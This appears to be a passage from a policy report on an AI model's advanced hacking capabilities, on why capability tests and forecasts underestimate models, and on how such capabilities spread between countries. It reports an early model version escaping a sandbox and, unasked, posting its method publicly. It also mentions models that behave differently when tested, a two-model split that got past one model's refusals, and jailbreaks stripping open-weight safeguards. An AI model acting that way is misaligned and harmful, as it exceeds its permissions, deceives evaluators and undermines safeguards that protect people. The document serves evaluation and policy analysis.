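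Both ranges were easier to attack than a well-run network. AISI started the model inside the network, there were no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own, but could not tell from these tests whether it would succeed against strong defences. The model's performance kept improving with more tokens, up to AISI's limit of 100 million per attempt.

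Two newer benchmarks from university researchers measure exploit writing more directly. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported the results for Anthropic, which ran the Claude models itself. ExploitBench uses 41 repaired flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser. Mythos Preview used 21 of them to gain full control of the engine. No other model gained full control under the same conditions, though one did so twice with its own proprietary tools. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, with a two-hour limit and the usual defences switched off. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 using the intended flaw, and Opus 4.6 on 15.

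### Seven months ahead in exploiting, unclear in finding

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit writing, into a single index. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead of the trend. Some commentators had called the two models equal, partly because they relied on tests of the early version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on older benchmarks.

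On Epoch AI's central estimate, the old trend would have produced a model this good at writing exploits by about November 2026. The estimate's interval puts the date anywhere from July 2026 to May 2027.

AISI's own trend supports the same conclusion. AISI estimates how long a human expert would need for the hardest hacking tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this time was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exceeded the faster trend, though AISI does not know whether they are an isolated jump or the start of a steeper trend. It also cannot tell how far Mythos Preview exceeded the trend, because its test set has only six tasks of eight hours or more and the model completed all six every time.

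The evidence on finding flaws is much less clear. The number of publicly recorded serious vulnerabilities from 21 large organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. But Anthropic was giving its partners up to $100 million in credits to search with, and a bigger search with an older model would have found more too. Epoch AI could not tell how much better Mythos Preview is at finding flaws on a fixed budget, but thought the model's main advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious.

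The most sceptical report came from the maintainers of curl, a data-transfer program with more than 20 billion installations. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, describes how someone with access to the model scanned about 178,000 lines of code for the project. The scan reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl security team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability, judged three to be false positives, and classed the last as an ordinary bug. Stenberg concluded that the excitement over the model was "primarily marketing".

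Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, so the easier flaws were gone before Mythos Preview was run on the code. Stenberg acknowledged this, and that the model may do better on other programs. He also stressed that modern AI tools in general find far more flaws than traditional code analysers. His experience is good evidence that Mythos Preview did not revolutionise the search for flaws in heavily checked code, but it is not evidence about exploit writing, where the measured gains are largest.

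### Whether Anthropic trained the skill directly

When a model suddenly improves at one skill, the developer has often trained it for that skill. A rival explanation of Mythos Preview's hacking capability is therefore that Anthropic used reinforcement learning on hacking tasks. In this kind of training, the model attempts a task many times, a program checks whether each attempt worked, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make successful behaviour more likely.

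Hacking suits the method well because there is a huge supply of free software to practise on, and checking whether an attack worked is far easier than devising one. Anthropic already had the tools, since it trained its models on programming in a similar way and had built hacking tests for its safety assessments. The scores also fit this explanation, with very large gains in hacking, substantial ones in programming and smaller ones in most other subjects. On this view, a larger model accounts for the broad improvement, and targeted practice accounts for the extra gain in hacking. This explanation is inferred without inside information.

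If the hypothesis is right, a rival could match Mythos Preview with a smaller model and a good set of practice tasks, which even developers of open-weight models could assemble within about a year. AISI has since found that open-weight models trail the leaders in hacking by less than the 6 to 10 months it measured for models released in 2025, as one would expect if the skill spreads quickly for any reason. If Anthropic's account is right, any model that becomes good enough at programming and reasoning will gain the skill, even if its developer tries to avoid it.

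Some evidence supports Anthropic's account. Anthropic tracks its models on an index that combines hundreds of benchmarks, and progress on it sped up with Mythos Preview, to between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier rate depending on where one divides the period. Anthropic attributed the speed-up to advances by its human researchers, which it described to outside reviewers but not to the public. One would expect a general speed-up if hacking improved along with everything else. But the index would look much the same if Anthropic had added hacking practice to a model that was improving anyway.

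The word "explicitly" also allows both accounts to be partly true. Training a model to program can include having it repair security holes, and Carlini and colleagues say that the same improvements that make the model better at patching flaws also make it better at exploiting them. A company could train heavily on such defensive tasks and still say accurately that it never trained the model to attack. Anthropic's denial is the only first-hand testimony and deserves more weight than a guess from the pattern of scores, but it doesn't rule out this possibility.

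A list of the tasks used in reinforcement learning would largely settle whether the capability emerged or was trained directly. Snapshots of the model taken during training would also help. If exploit scores rose sharply during reinforcement learning while programming scores barely moved, that would support direct training, while a rise in both would support Anthropic's account. The cleanest experiment would be to train two smaller models identically, except that one is given no security tasks. Outsiders could train an open-weight model on attacks and measure how well it hacks, but a success would show only that direct training is sufficient, not that Anthropic used it, and would create another dangerous model.

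Outsiders have none of the evidence that would settle whether the capability emerged. Anthropic's public description of the training mentions web text, public and private datasets and text from other models, followed by "substantial post-training and fine-tuning", but does not list the training tasks.

Much of the evidence for the capability was also secret at first. At the announcement, more than 99% of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had found were still unpatched, so publishing them would have helped attackers. Anthropic instead published hashes, which are digital fingerprints of the documents it was withholding. The hashes allow the company to prove later that it had those documents at the time, without revealing their contents before then. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that there was "something fishy" in the company's later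 figures and that asking people to trust it without the details was a big problem.

### The four senses applied

Whether the skill appeared suddenly depends on the measure. On The Last Ones, Opus 4.6 never completed the takeover and Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts, but the average number of steps completed rose only from 16 to 22. As with the ten-step intrusion, small gains in reliability can account for much of the jump. With 32 independent steps, a model would need about 96% reliability per step to complete 3 attempts in 10, and about 98% to complete 6 in 10.

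They explain the results of ExploitBench less well, because it gives partial credit for 16 separate capabilities. All the models tested could trigger the flaws. Those from Opus 4.6 onwards could begin to build on them, but only Mythos Preview could reliably get out of the engine's sandbox. This looks more like a real threshold, although the benchmark compares finished products from different companies rather than progressively larger models in a single series. Anthropic's own snapshots might show a gradual rise.

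Anthropic says nobody set out to give Claude Mythos Preview its hacking skill, and the public has only the company's word for this. Even by that account, Anthropic was aiming for excellent programming, which is a closely related skill.

AISI had been tracking progress since 2023, so further improvement was expected, but the size of the step was a surprise. Anthropic had some warning, because early signs during training suggested the model would be very capable. Before letting staff use it widely, the company held a 24-hour review to check that the model would not damage internal systems. Internal use began on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. Anthropic also discussed the model's hacking skills with US officials and gave government organisations access for testing. Governments not included in these discussions or tests had no comparable notice.

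Late discovery is the sense of "emergence" that fits this case least, because Anthropic found the hacking skill before releasing the model. But AISI's testing did not find the skill's upper limit, because scores were still rising when the budget ran out.

Anthropic did learn late about a tendency. In one test, a simulated user told an early version to break out of a sealed-off computer and send a message to a researcher. Its success demonstrated a capability, but it then posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites without being asked. Anthropic admits that it did not know how risky these early versions were when it first let staff use them, partly because its automated tests did not imitate long sessions on networked computers. It saw no equally severe incidents with the final version. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*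 (Kovacs, 2026) says Anthropic reported that a successor, Mythos 5.2, was better at finding flaws and less prone to escape in controlled tests.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic called its restricted release Project Glasswing. It wanted to give defenders a head start because it assumed that other companies would soon have similar models and might release them without safeguards. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners, all based in the United States, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Besides the $100 million in credits, Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

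The partners could use the model only for security work. Anthropic ran automated monitors to detect misuse but did not use them to block requests, because legitimate testing can look just like an attack. The company said a public release would require much stronger safeguards than anyone had yet developed.

After a month, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects itself, and its progress report, *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026), shows how the numbers shrink between discovery and repair:

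- Mythos Preview estimated that 6,202 of its findings were serious.
- Human reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these. They found 1,587 to be genuine and 1,094 to be both genuine and serious.
- Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers.
- The maintainers had patched 75.

Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. Some of the shortfall arose because the usual 90 days for repairs had not yet passed.

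In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. At the time, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. It released Mythos 5, a modestly stronger model, the same month, and the US government suspended access to it with an export order. In October, Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into a broader scheme with three levels of access for qualified security professionals.

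Repairs remained far behind discoveries. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings reported by Anthropic by November, of which 217 were marked as fixed. Since September the list had grown by nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes. The curl project had rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not vulnerabilities. VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, also found that attackers were using only two of the published flaws. But the figure of 217 understates the benefit, because it evidently leaves out repairs that partners make to their own products. Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox.

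## Why tests and forecasts miss capabilities

Anthropic and AISI noticed Mythos Preview's hacking skill before the public could use the model, partly because they had hacking tests in place before it existed. Much of what governments know about dangerous capabilities comes from such tests and from forecasts of what the next models will do, but both tests and forecasts have tended to underestimate the models.

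### From a threat to a decision

A dangerous-capability test begins with a threat scenario, which is a guess about who might do what harm with the model. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, one scenario was a person with only a basic technical background trying to make a biological weapon. Testers can't carry out that scenario, so they need a substitute task. According to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Anthropic ran a trial comparing how well novices did with the model and with other tools, such as Google or older models.

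Testers have to bring out the most a model can do, using prompts, tools, further training or more running time. This is called elicitation. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 without its usual safeguards, because a refusal would have shown only how the model tends to behave. Biosecurity experts graded the results, and Anthropic found that performance was significantly better with Claude Opus 4 than with the other tools.

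Finally, someone has to interpret the score. Anthropic had promised stricter safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use such weapons. It had not established that Claude Opus 4 could do this, but it "could not rule out" the possibility, so it applied the safeguards as a precaution.

Any of these steps can go wrong:

- The scenario may be the wrong one. A trial with novices reveals little about how much the model would help a trained virologist.
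- The task may be a poor substitute. Nobody in the trial built a weapon, and Ho and Berg, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, question how well such tests capture the danger from amateurs. Anthropic also ran about nine other kinds of biological test, including virology questions and attempts to evade the screening of DNA orders.
- Elicitation may be too weak. Some models can also tell a test from real use and change their behaviour, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).
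- The score may rest on too few attempts, or the test may be too easy to separate a strong model from a much stronger one.
- The people deciding may explain away a bad result. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, warn that developers close to a deadline may dismiss early signs of danger as false alarms. Developers may also report the risk only after adding safeguards, which hides what the model could do if the safeguards failed.

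### Skills nobody tested for

A tester has to think of a skill before testing for it. CFG compares testers to people on an Easter egg hunt who don't know how many eggs there are. After ChatGPT's release, two researchers asked it to repeat the string "SolidGoldMagikarp", and it defined the word "distribute" instead. OpenAI is unlikely to have thought of testing for this. The quirk was harmless, but a dangerous skill could go unnoticed in the same way. CFG also quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that some of a model's abilities are discovered only once a very large number of people are using it.

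Even when tests cover a skill, they can miss rare behaviour. If testers run 100 independent trials and never see a behaviour, they can be about 95% confident that it occurs in fewer than 3% of such cases (0.97^100 is about 0.05). But if a million people each use the model once, a 1% rate would mean about 10,000 occurrences. The calculation also applies only to cases like the ones tested, and rewording a question can change the model's answer. CFG notes that the UK institute has said it will not designate any AI system as "safe".

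### Budgets that stop a model early

A model working on a long task uses tokens to write out its reasoning, run commands and read the results. Testers usually cap the total number of tokens to save money and keep scores comparable. The cap used to matter little because older models got stuck, and extra tokens did not help them.

In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported tests by AISI and the security company Irregular in which recent models made good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as testers typically allowed. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. AISI warned that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which could be enough to cross a capability threshold.

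Ordinary criminals can afford these budgets. At 50 million tokens, an attempt cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Testing a model costs more because it requires repeated attempts at many tasks, but at that average price, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost only about $3,600. Newer models may cost more per token.

A low token cap reduces results most on long tasks. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the number of tokens a model needed rose roughly in line with the time a skilled human would take. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens, an hour-long task took millions, and a week's work could take billions. No model completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, with a budget of less than 30 million tokens.

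The cap also affects the estimated rate of progress. AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, based on tests capped at 2.5 million tokens. Under that cap, the best models could reliably complete tasks that take a human about 2 hours, compared with about 14 hours when the budget was 50 million tokens. For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the higher budget, which is the difference between doubling every five months and every three.

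Larger budgets don't help on every benchmark. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, mostly researchers at AISI, raised the budgets on five benchmarks outside hacking. The table shows the average gain beyond the highest budget that published tests typically use.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain (points out of 100) |
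|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains in the top two rows varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The two programming benchmarks already have large token budgets, but HealthBench had a tiny one and still gained almost nothing. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit.

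Feedback from the tester can also raise scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models answer again added 25 points when they were told whether each answer was right, but only 9 when they weren't. Hackers get this kind of feedback because they can usually see whether an exploit has worked.

Because newer models gained more from large budgets than older ones, a test with a fixed budget will understate each generation's capabilities by more than the last. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting how the score changes with the budget instead of a single figure. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, it is only a minimum estimate of the model's capability. Scores do sometimes level off, as when the newer version of Mythos Preview stopped improving on The Last Ones within the 100-million-token limit, at a high average number of steps.

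### Tests that are too easy

A benchmark is saturated when the best models solve nearly everything in it. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, no public test of exploit writing was hard enough to measure the model's skill, according to Cheng and colleagues. Anthropic had the model look for unknown flaws in real software and exploit them. This showed that the model could write exploits, but not precisely how well. Two harder benchmarks came out in the following weeks.

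AISI has the same problem with its collection of shorter hacking tasks. Without a cap on tokens, the best models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate how long a task must be before they fail. It keeps the cap of 2.5 million tokens so that it can still compare models, though it knows the cap understates what every model can do. In May 2026 the longest task in the collection was 12 hours, so unless AISI has since added longer ones, its 14-hour estimate is an extrapolation. AISI is now building harder simulated networks, including some with active defenders.

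### Improvements after the test

A test result applies to one version of a model used in one way. The developer may keep training the model. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, and the later version completed a simulated industrial network that the earlier one could not. Users can also improve a finished model with better prompts, extra tools or fine-tuning.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated how much additions made after training improve a model. They took the score of a model trained with compute C and given an addition, then estimated the compute C′ that a model without the addition would need for the same score. The ratio C′/C is the compute-equivalent gain. Most of the additions they surveyed had a gain of more than 5, and some more than 20.

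| Addition | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times higher |
| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Generating 100 answers and using a second model to pick the best | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 0.05% | 200 times higher |
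| Fine-tuning to follow instructions | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other benchmarks | 0.3% | Unchanged |

The computing used to train GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million. An addition at 0.1% of that cost would be $50,000, so many more people can afford to improve a frontier model than to train one.

Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other researchers' papers and had little confidence in any single estimate. Each gain applies to particular tasks, and they did not know how the gains would combine or whether bigger models would gain as much. Developers have since built step-by-step reasoning and tool use into their products, so users can't get those gains again. But the models in AISI's 2026 tests already had both, and a larger budget still made them much better at hacking.

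Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer", which means starting precautions before a model reaches the level of capability considered dangerous. If additions made after training are likely to improve a model as much as five times the training compute would, its developer should prepare for what a model trained with that much compute could do. Developers would have to forecast the size of the buffer, because nobody can measure the effect of methods that don't exist yet.

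### Combinations of systems

Developers mostly test models one at a time, but people can use several together. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) defines emergence in a group as behaviour that none of its members shows alone. A termite colony, for example, can build a mound that no single termite could. It gives the hypothetical example of three narrow AI systems, one that plans research, one that predicts the properties of molecules and one that synthesises chemicals. Connected in a loop, these might design and test dangerous compounds, even though none of them could do so alone. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) similarly suggests that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any task humans routinely do, might first appear as a network of more limited agents that pass each task to whichever is best at it.

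These are mostly conjectures. In early 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no case in which a group of advanced AI agents had developed collective agency or in which such agency posed an obvious risk. They did describe an experiment by Jones and colleagues (2024) on a simpler danger. It paired Claude 3 Opus, which was highly capable for its time but refused harmful requests, with Llama 2 70B, a weaker model whose safeguards the researchers had bypassed. To produce deliberately insecure code, the researchers gave the difficult but innocent-looking parts of the work to Claude and the rest to Llama. The two models together succeeded in 43% of attempts, while neither succeeded more than 3% of the time alone.

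The experimenters had combined the ability of one model with the compliance of the other, without either gaining a new skill. Tests of either model alone would have missed the danger. Testing every combination is impractical, since 20 models form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. The models may also belong to companies in different countries, none of which has full information about the others' systems.

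### What weak or late testing costs

Bova and colleagues built a mathematical model of how these failures delay the discovery of a dangerous capability. They rate danger on a single scale from 0 to 10, with a threshold at 5. Tests at each level have a sensitivity, k, which measures how readily they detect a capability at that level. If k is constant and an AI model is d units past the threshold, the chance that the tests have missed the crossing is exp(−k × d).

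Suppose one tester has a sensitivity of 2 and another has 0.5, values that reproduce the published results. The last two columns show what happens if each tester stops developing good tests beyond level 6, so that its sensitivity above that level drops to 0.1.

| Distance past the threshold | k = 2 throughout | k = 0.5 throughout | k = 2, then 0.1 | k = 0.5, then 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 14% | 61% | 14% | 61% |
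| 2 units | 2% | 37% | 12% | 55% |
| 5 units | Under 0.1% | 8% | 9% | 41% |

If danger rises by one unit per period, the more sensitive tests detect that a model has crossed the threshold half a period late on average, and the less sensitive ones one and a half periods late. Once models are 5 units past the threshold, a good tester who neglected the highest levels is about as likely to have missed the crossing as a poor tester who covered every level. If the threshold is above the level where testing becomes sparse, both miss the crossing more than 80% of the time.

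Starting late makes the problem worse, because testers have less time to build the same tests and know less about how fast danger has been rising, and so about which levels of danger to test for. Bova and colleagues also simulated developers who fund testing well at first and then cut back as competition grows. The tests stay accurate for a while, but the underestimate of danger grows abruptly just past the threshold, after a run of good results has made the danger look well understood. The researchers recommend dividing the money between tests near the current level of danger and tests well above it.

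The percentages are illustrative and can't be applied to any real laboratory. The model simplifies reality by placing danger on a single scale and leaving out false alarms. Bova and colleagues could not work out the sensitivity of the real evaluations they looked at.

### Forecasts that were too slow

Test designers have to forecast AI progress to decide how hard to make the next test. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored a year and a half of predictions about AI and found that most groups had expected too little progress (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

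| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | 32% (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that models complete 80% of the time, as measured by the non-profit METR | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

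Todd, who was more optimistic about AI than most, made the two benchmark forecasts after joining a forecasting panel in August 2025. He did not expect FrontierMath scores to reach 97% until 2030. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved such a problem in September 2026, although nobody had formally validated the result when he wrote.

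Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he was unsure whether the faster pace would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low scores. On many benchmarks, a rise from 2% to 4% is about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, so a model that has just gained two points may be about to gain ten. He says his forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025.

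Todd chose which predictions to review, and most of the misses result from the same faster trend, so they are not independent evidence of a permanent bias. He and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or economic output so far, and his revenue forecast of $225 billion may prove too high. None of the forecasts in the table is about a dangerous capability, but AISI's record on hacking is similar. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded AISI's estimated trend within months of AISI revising it upwards.

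### What testing has caught

Testing has still caught some dangerous capabilities before general release. Cheng and colleagues say that Anthropic's biggest worry from its internal tests of Mythos Preview was the model's ability to combine software flaws into complete attacks, and that this was a main reason for restricting access. A year earlier, better scores on biological tests led Anthropic to release Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards.

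In both cases the tests covered a danger that Anthropic had already thought of, so they provide little evidence about how well testing finds unexpected ones. Nor can anyone count the capabilities that testers have missed, because a missed capability becomes known only when somebody finds it by chance or uses it.

Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4 were inconclusive, so its decision rule mattered as much as the tests. If the company had required proof that the model was dangerous, it would have released it with ordinary safeguards. Instead it required evidence that the model was safe enough without extra protection, and it added the protection because it lacked that evidence. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* says the company might remove or adjust the measures if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold for them.

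## How a capability developed in one country reaches others

A dangerous capability can leave its country of origin as an online service, a model file, or the knowledge needed to rebuild it. Its effects can also cross a border while the model stays where it is. These routes differ in speed and in who could block them.

| Route | What crosses the border | How fast | Who could stop it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
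| Access sold online | Requests and answers | The day the service opens | The developer or its government | Documented |
| Copying from a model's outputs | Answers in bulk | Months | The developer, in part | US investigators report cases |
| Independent rediscovery | At most, the news that it can be done | Weeks to months | Only the rival or its own government | Documented |
| Downloadable weights | The model itself | Hours | The developer, before release | Documented |
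| Theft or leak of weights | The model itself | Hours, perhaps unnoticed | Whoever guards the computers | Leak documented |
| Shared software and finance | The damage | Minutes to days | Whoever repairs the systems | Documented |
| Disease | A pathogen | Days to weeks | Health authorities, in part | Inferred from tests |
| An AI system outside its developer's control | The system's actions | Minutes to hours | The developer, if it notices | Documented |

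### Access sold online, and copies made from it

A company that sells access to a model keeps the weights on its own computers. It can monitor use, refuse requests and close accounts, and its government can order it to suspend the service, as the US government did with Mythos 5. Unless the company or its government restricts access, customers abroad get a new capability as soon as customers at home do.

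These controls depend on the company knowing who its customers are. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on Chinese AI models. They wrote that, according to federal investigations, major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks, which disguise a user's location, to collect answers from American frontier models.

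The purpose of collecting answers is usually distillation. A developer sends a strong model many questions, saves the answers, and fine-tunes its own model to reproduce them. The traffic can look like ordinary use. But the copy learns only what the answers show, so it learns nothing about writing exploits from a model that refuses to write them. The developer also needs a capable model to start from and the computing power to train it. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

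The chairmen conclude that much of China's apparent progress comes from capabilities extracted from American models. Extraction can't easily be the whole explanation for hacking, because Anthropic never offered Mythos Preview to the public. A Chinese developer would have had to learn from other models or develop the skill itself.

### Rivals that get there on their own

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed Anthropic's Mythos Preview within the same month. China's Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August, 129 days after Anthropic's announcement. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai considered the model so capable of finding and exploiting flaws that it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards.

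*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai set out to build a better programming model and deliberately added training data and practice environments that also made it good at finding exploits. Anthropic says it did not aim for the same skill in Mythos Preview. A capability can therefore be emergent in the first model that has it and a training target in the next. Once a company announces a surprising skill, its rivals know the skill is attainable, and foreign governments can do little to stop them from pursuing it, although export controls on chips may slow them down.

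How closely GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview depends on the task. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an analysis for Anthropic, found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete exploits on its own. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that it produced 50 working exploits in 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference that could be due to chance. GLM-5.3 has more difficulty with long attacks. The security firm Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). That was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, but the leading closed models did better.

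Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial reason to stress the danger of a free rival. But as Fasano and colleagues note, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking. As recently as July, when American and British government testers gave another Chinese model, Kimi K3, the 41 tasks of ExploitBench, it never managed to run its own code on the target. The best closed models did so on 20 tasks on average.

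### Why nobody can recall a release

A model's weights are a computer file, and every copy works as well as the original. If a developer takes down its download page, the copies other people already hold keep working, and the developer can't see who is running them. A corrected version replaces the old one only for users who choose to install it. A court can order a website in its own country to remove the file, but it can't remove copies from hard drives abroad.

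The developer also loses most of its safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that monitoring requests, filtering them and banning users all require control over access. The developer can still train the model to refuse, but anyone with the weights can often undo that training easily. The two chairmen estimate that stripping out GLM-5.3's safeguards would cost a few thousand dollars of computing. Attackers may not even need to spend that. In simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques got past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

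Running the model costs little too. AISI estimates that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt on a simulated network, using 100 million tokens, cost $46 with GLM-5.2 (the predecessor of GLM-5.3) and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The same attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. A model with hundreds of billions of weights won't fit on an ordinary computer, but a user can rent the hardware.

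The House Homeland Security Committee report is most useful as evidence of how far such files spread without leaving a record. The two committees spent seven months examining how American companies use Chinese models, drawing on documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), they found that customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. They also found that DoorDash has approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run.

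Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or signed a contract with one, so sales figures are a poor measure of how widely businesses use the models. The chairmen add that anyone can adapt a model, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing its origin. If investigators who can request company documents struggle to trace ordinary business use, they have little chance of finding every criminal who has a copy.

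The chairmen compare the models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Congress received a warning about that equipment in 2012 and later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen worry mainly about dependence on Chinese suppliers, which is a different problem from the spread of dangerous capabilities. DoorDash, for example, estimated that replacing one deeply embedded model would take six months. But a customer-service assistant running on American servers is not in itself a hacking threat, and the committees accept that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China.

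Weights can also spread without the developer's consent. In 2023 somebody posted the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model on a public forum about a week after Meta began offering them to approved researchers. Theft by a foreign intelligence service would be harder to detect, because the developer would still have its copy and the thief would have good reason to keep the theft secret. A lack of public cases would therefore not rule it out.

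### How far behind open-weight models are

The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones gives defenders time to prepare. Researchers measure the lag by finding the closed model that an open-weight model matches and comparing their release dates. In May, CAISI (2026) produced one of the longest estimates, for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several shorter estimates, the latest from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

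| Estimate | Open-weight model | Lag in general ability | Lag in hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Average of the leading models | 3 months | – |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months | – |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Average of the leading models since January | 4 months | – |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | – | 4 to 7 months |
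| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | – | 6 to 7 months |

Estimates of how far open models lag differ partly because they use different tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 4 to 6 months on those with public questions but 8 to 10 months on those with private ones, possibly because developers tune their models, deliberately or not, to tests they can see. AISI also found different lags on different types of hacking test. GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier on short tasks that isolate one skill, but it was nearly seven months behind on simulated networks.

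The table doesn't show whether the lag in hacking is growing or shrinking, because the two latest estimates use different methods. The chairmen say it is no longer safe to assume Chinese models are six months behind in cybersecurity. The GLM-5.3 results on exploit writing support that claim, but Barry's broader index ranks GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of early 2026, before Mythos Preview.

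### When defenders run out of time

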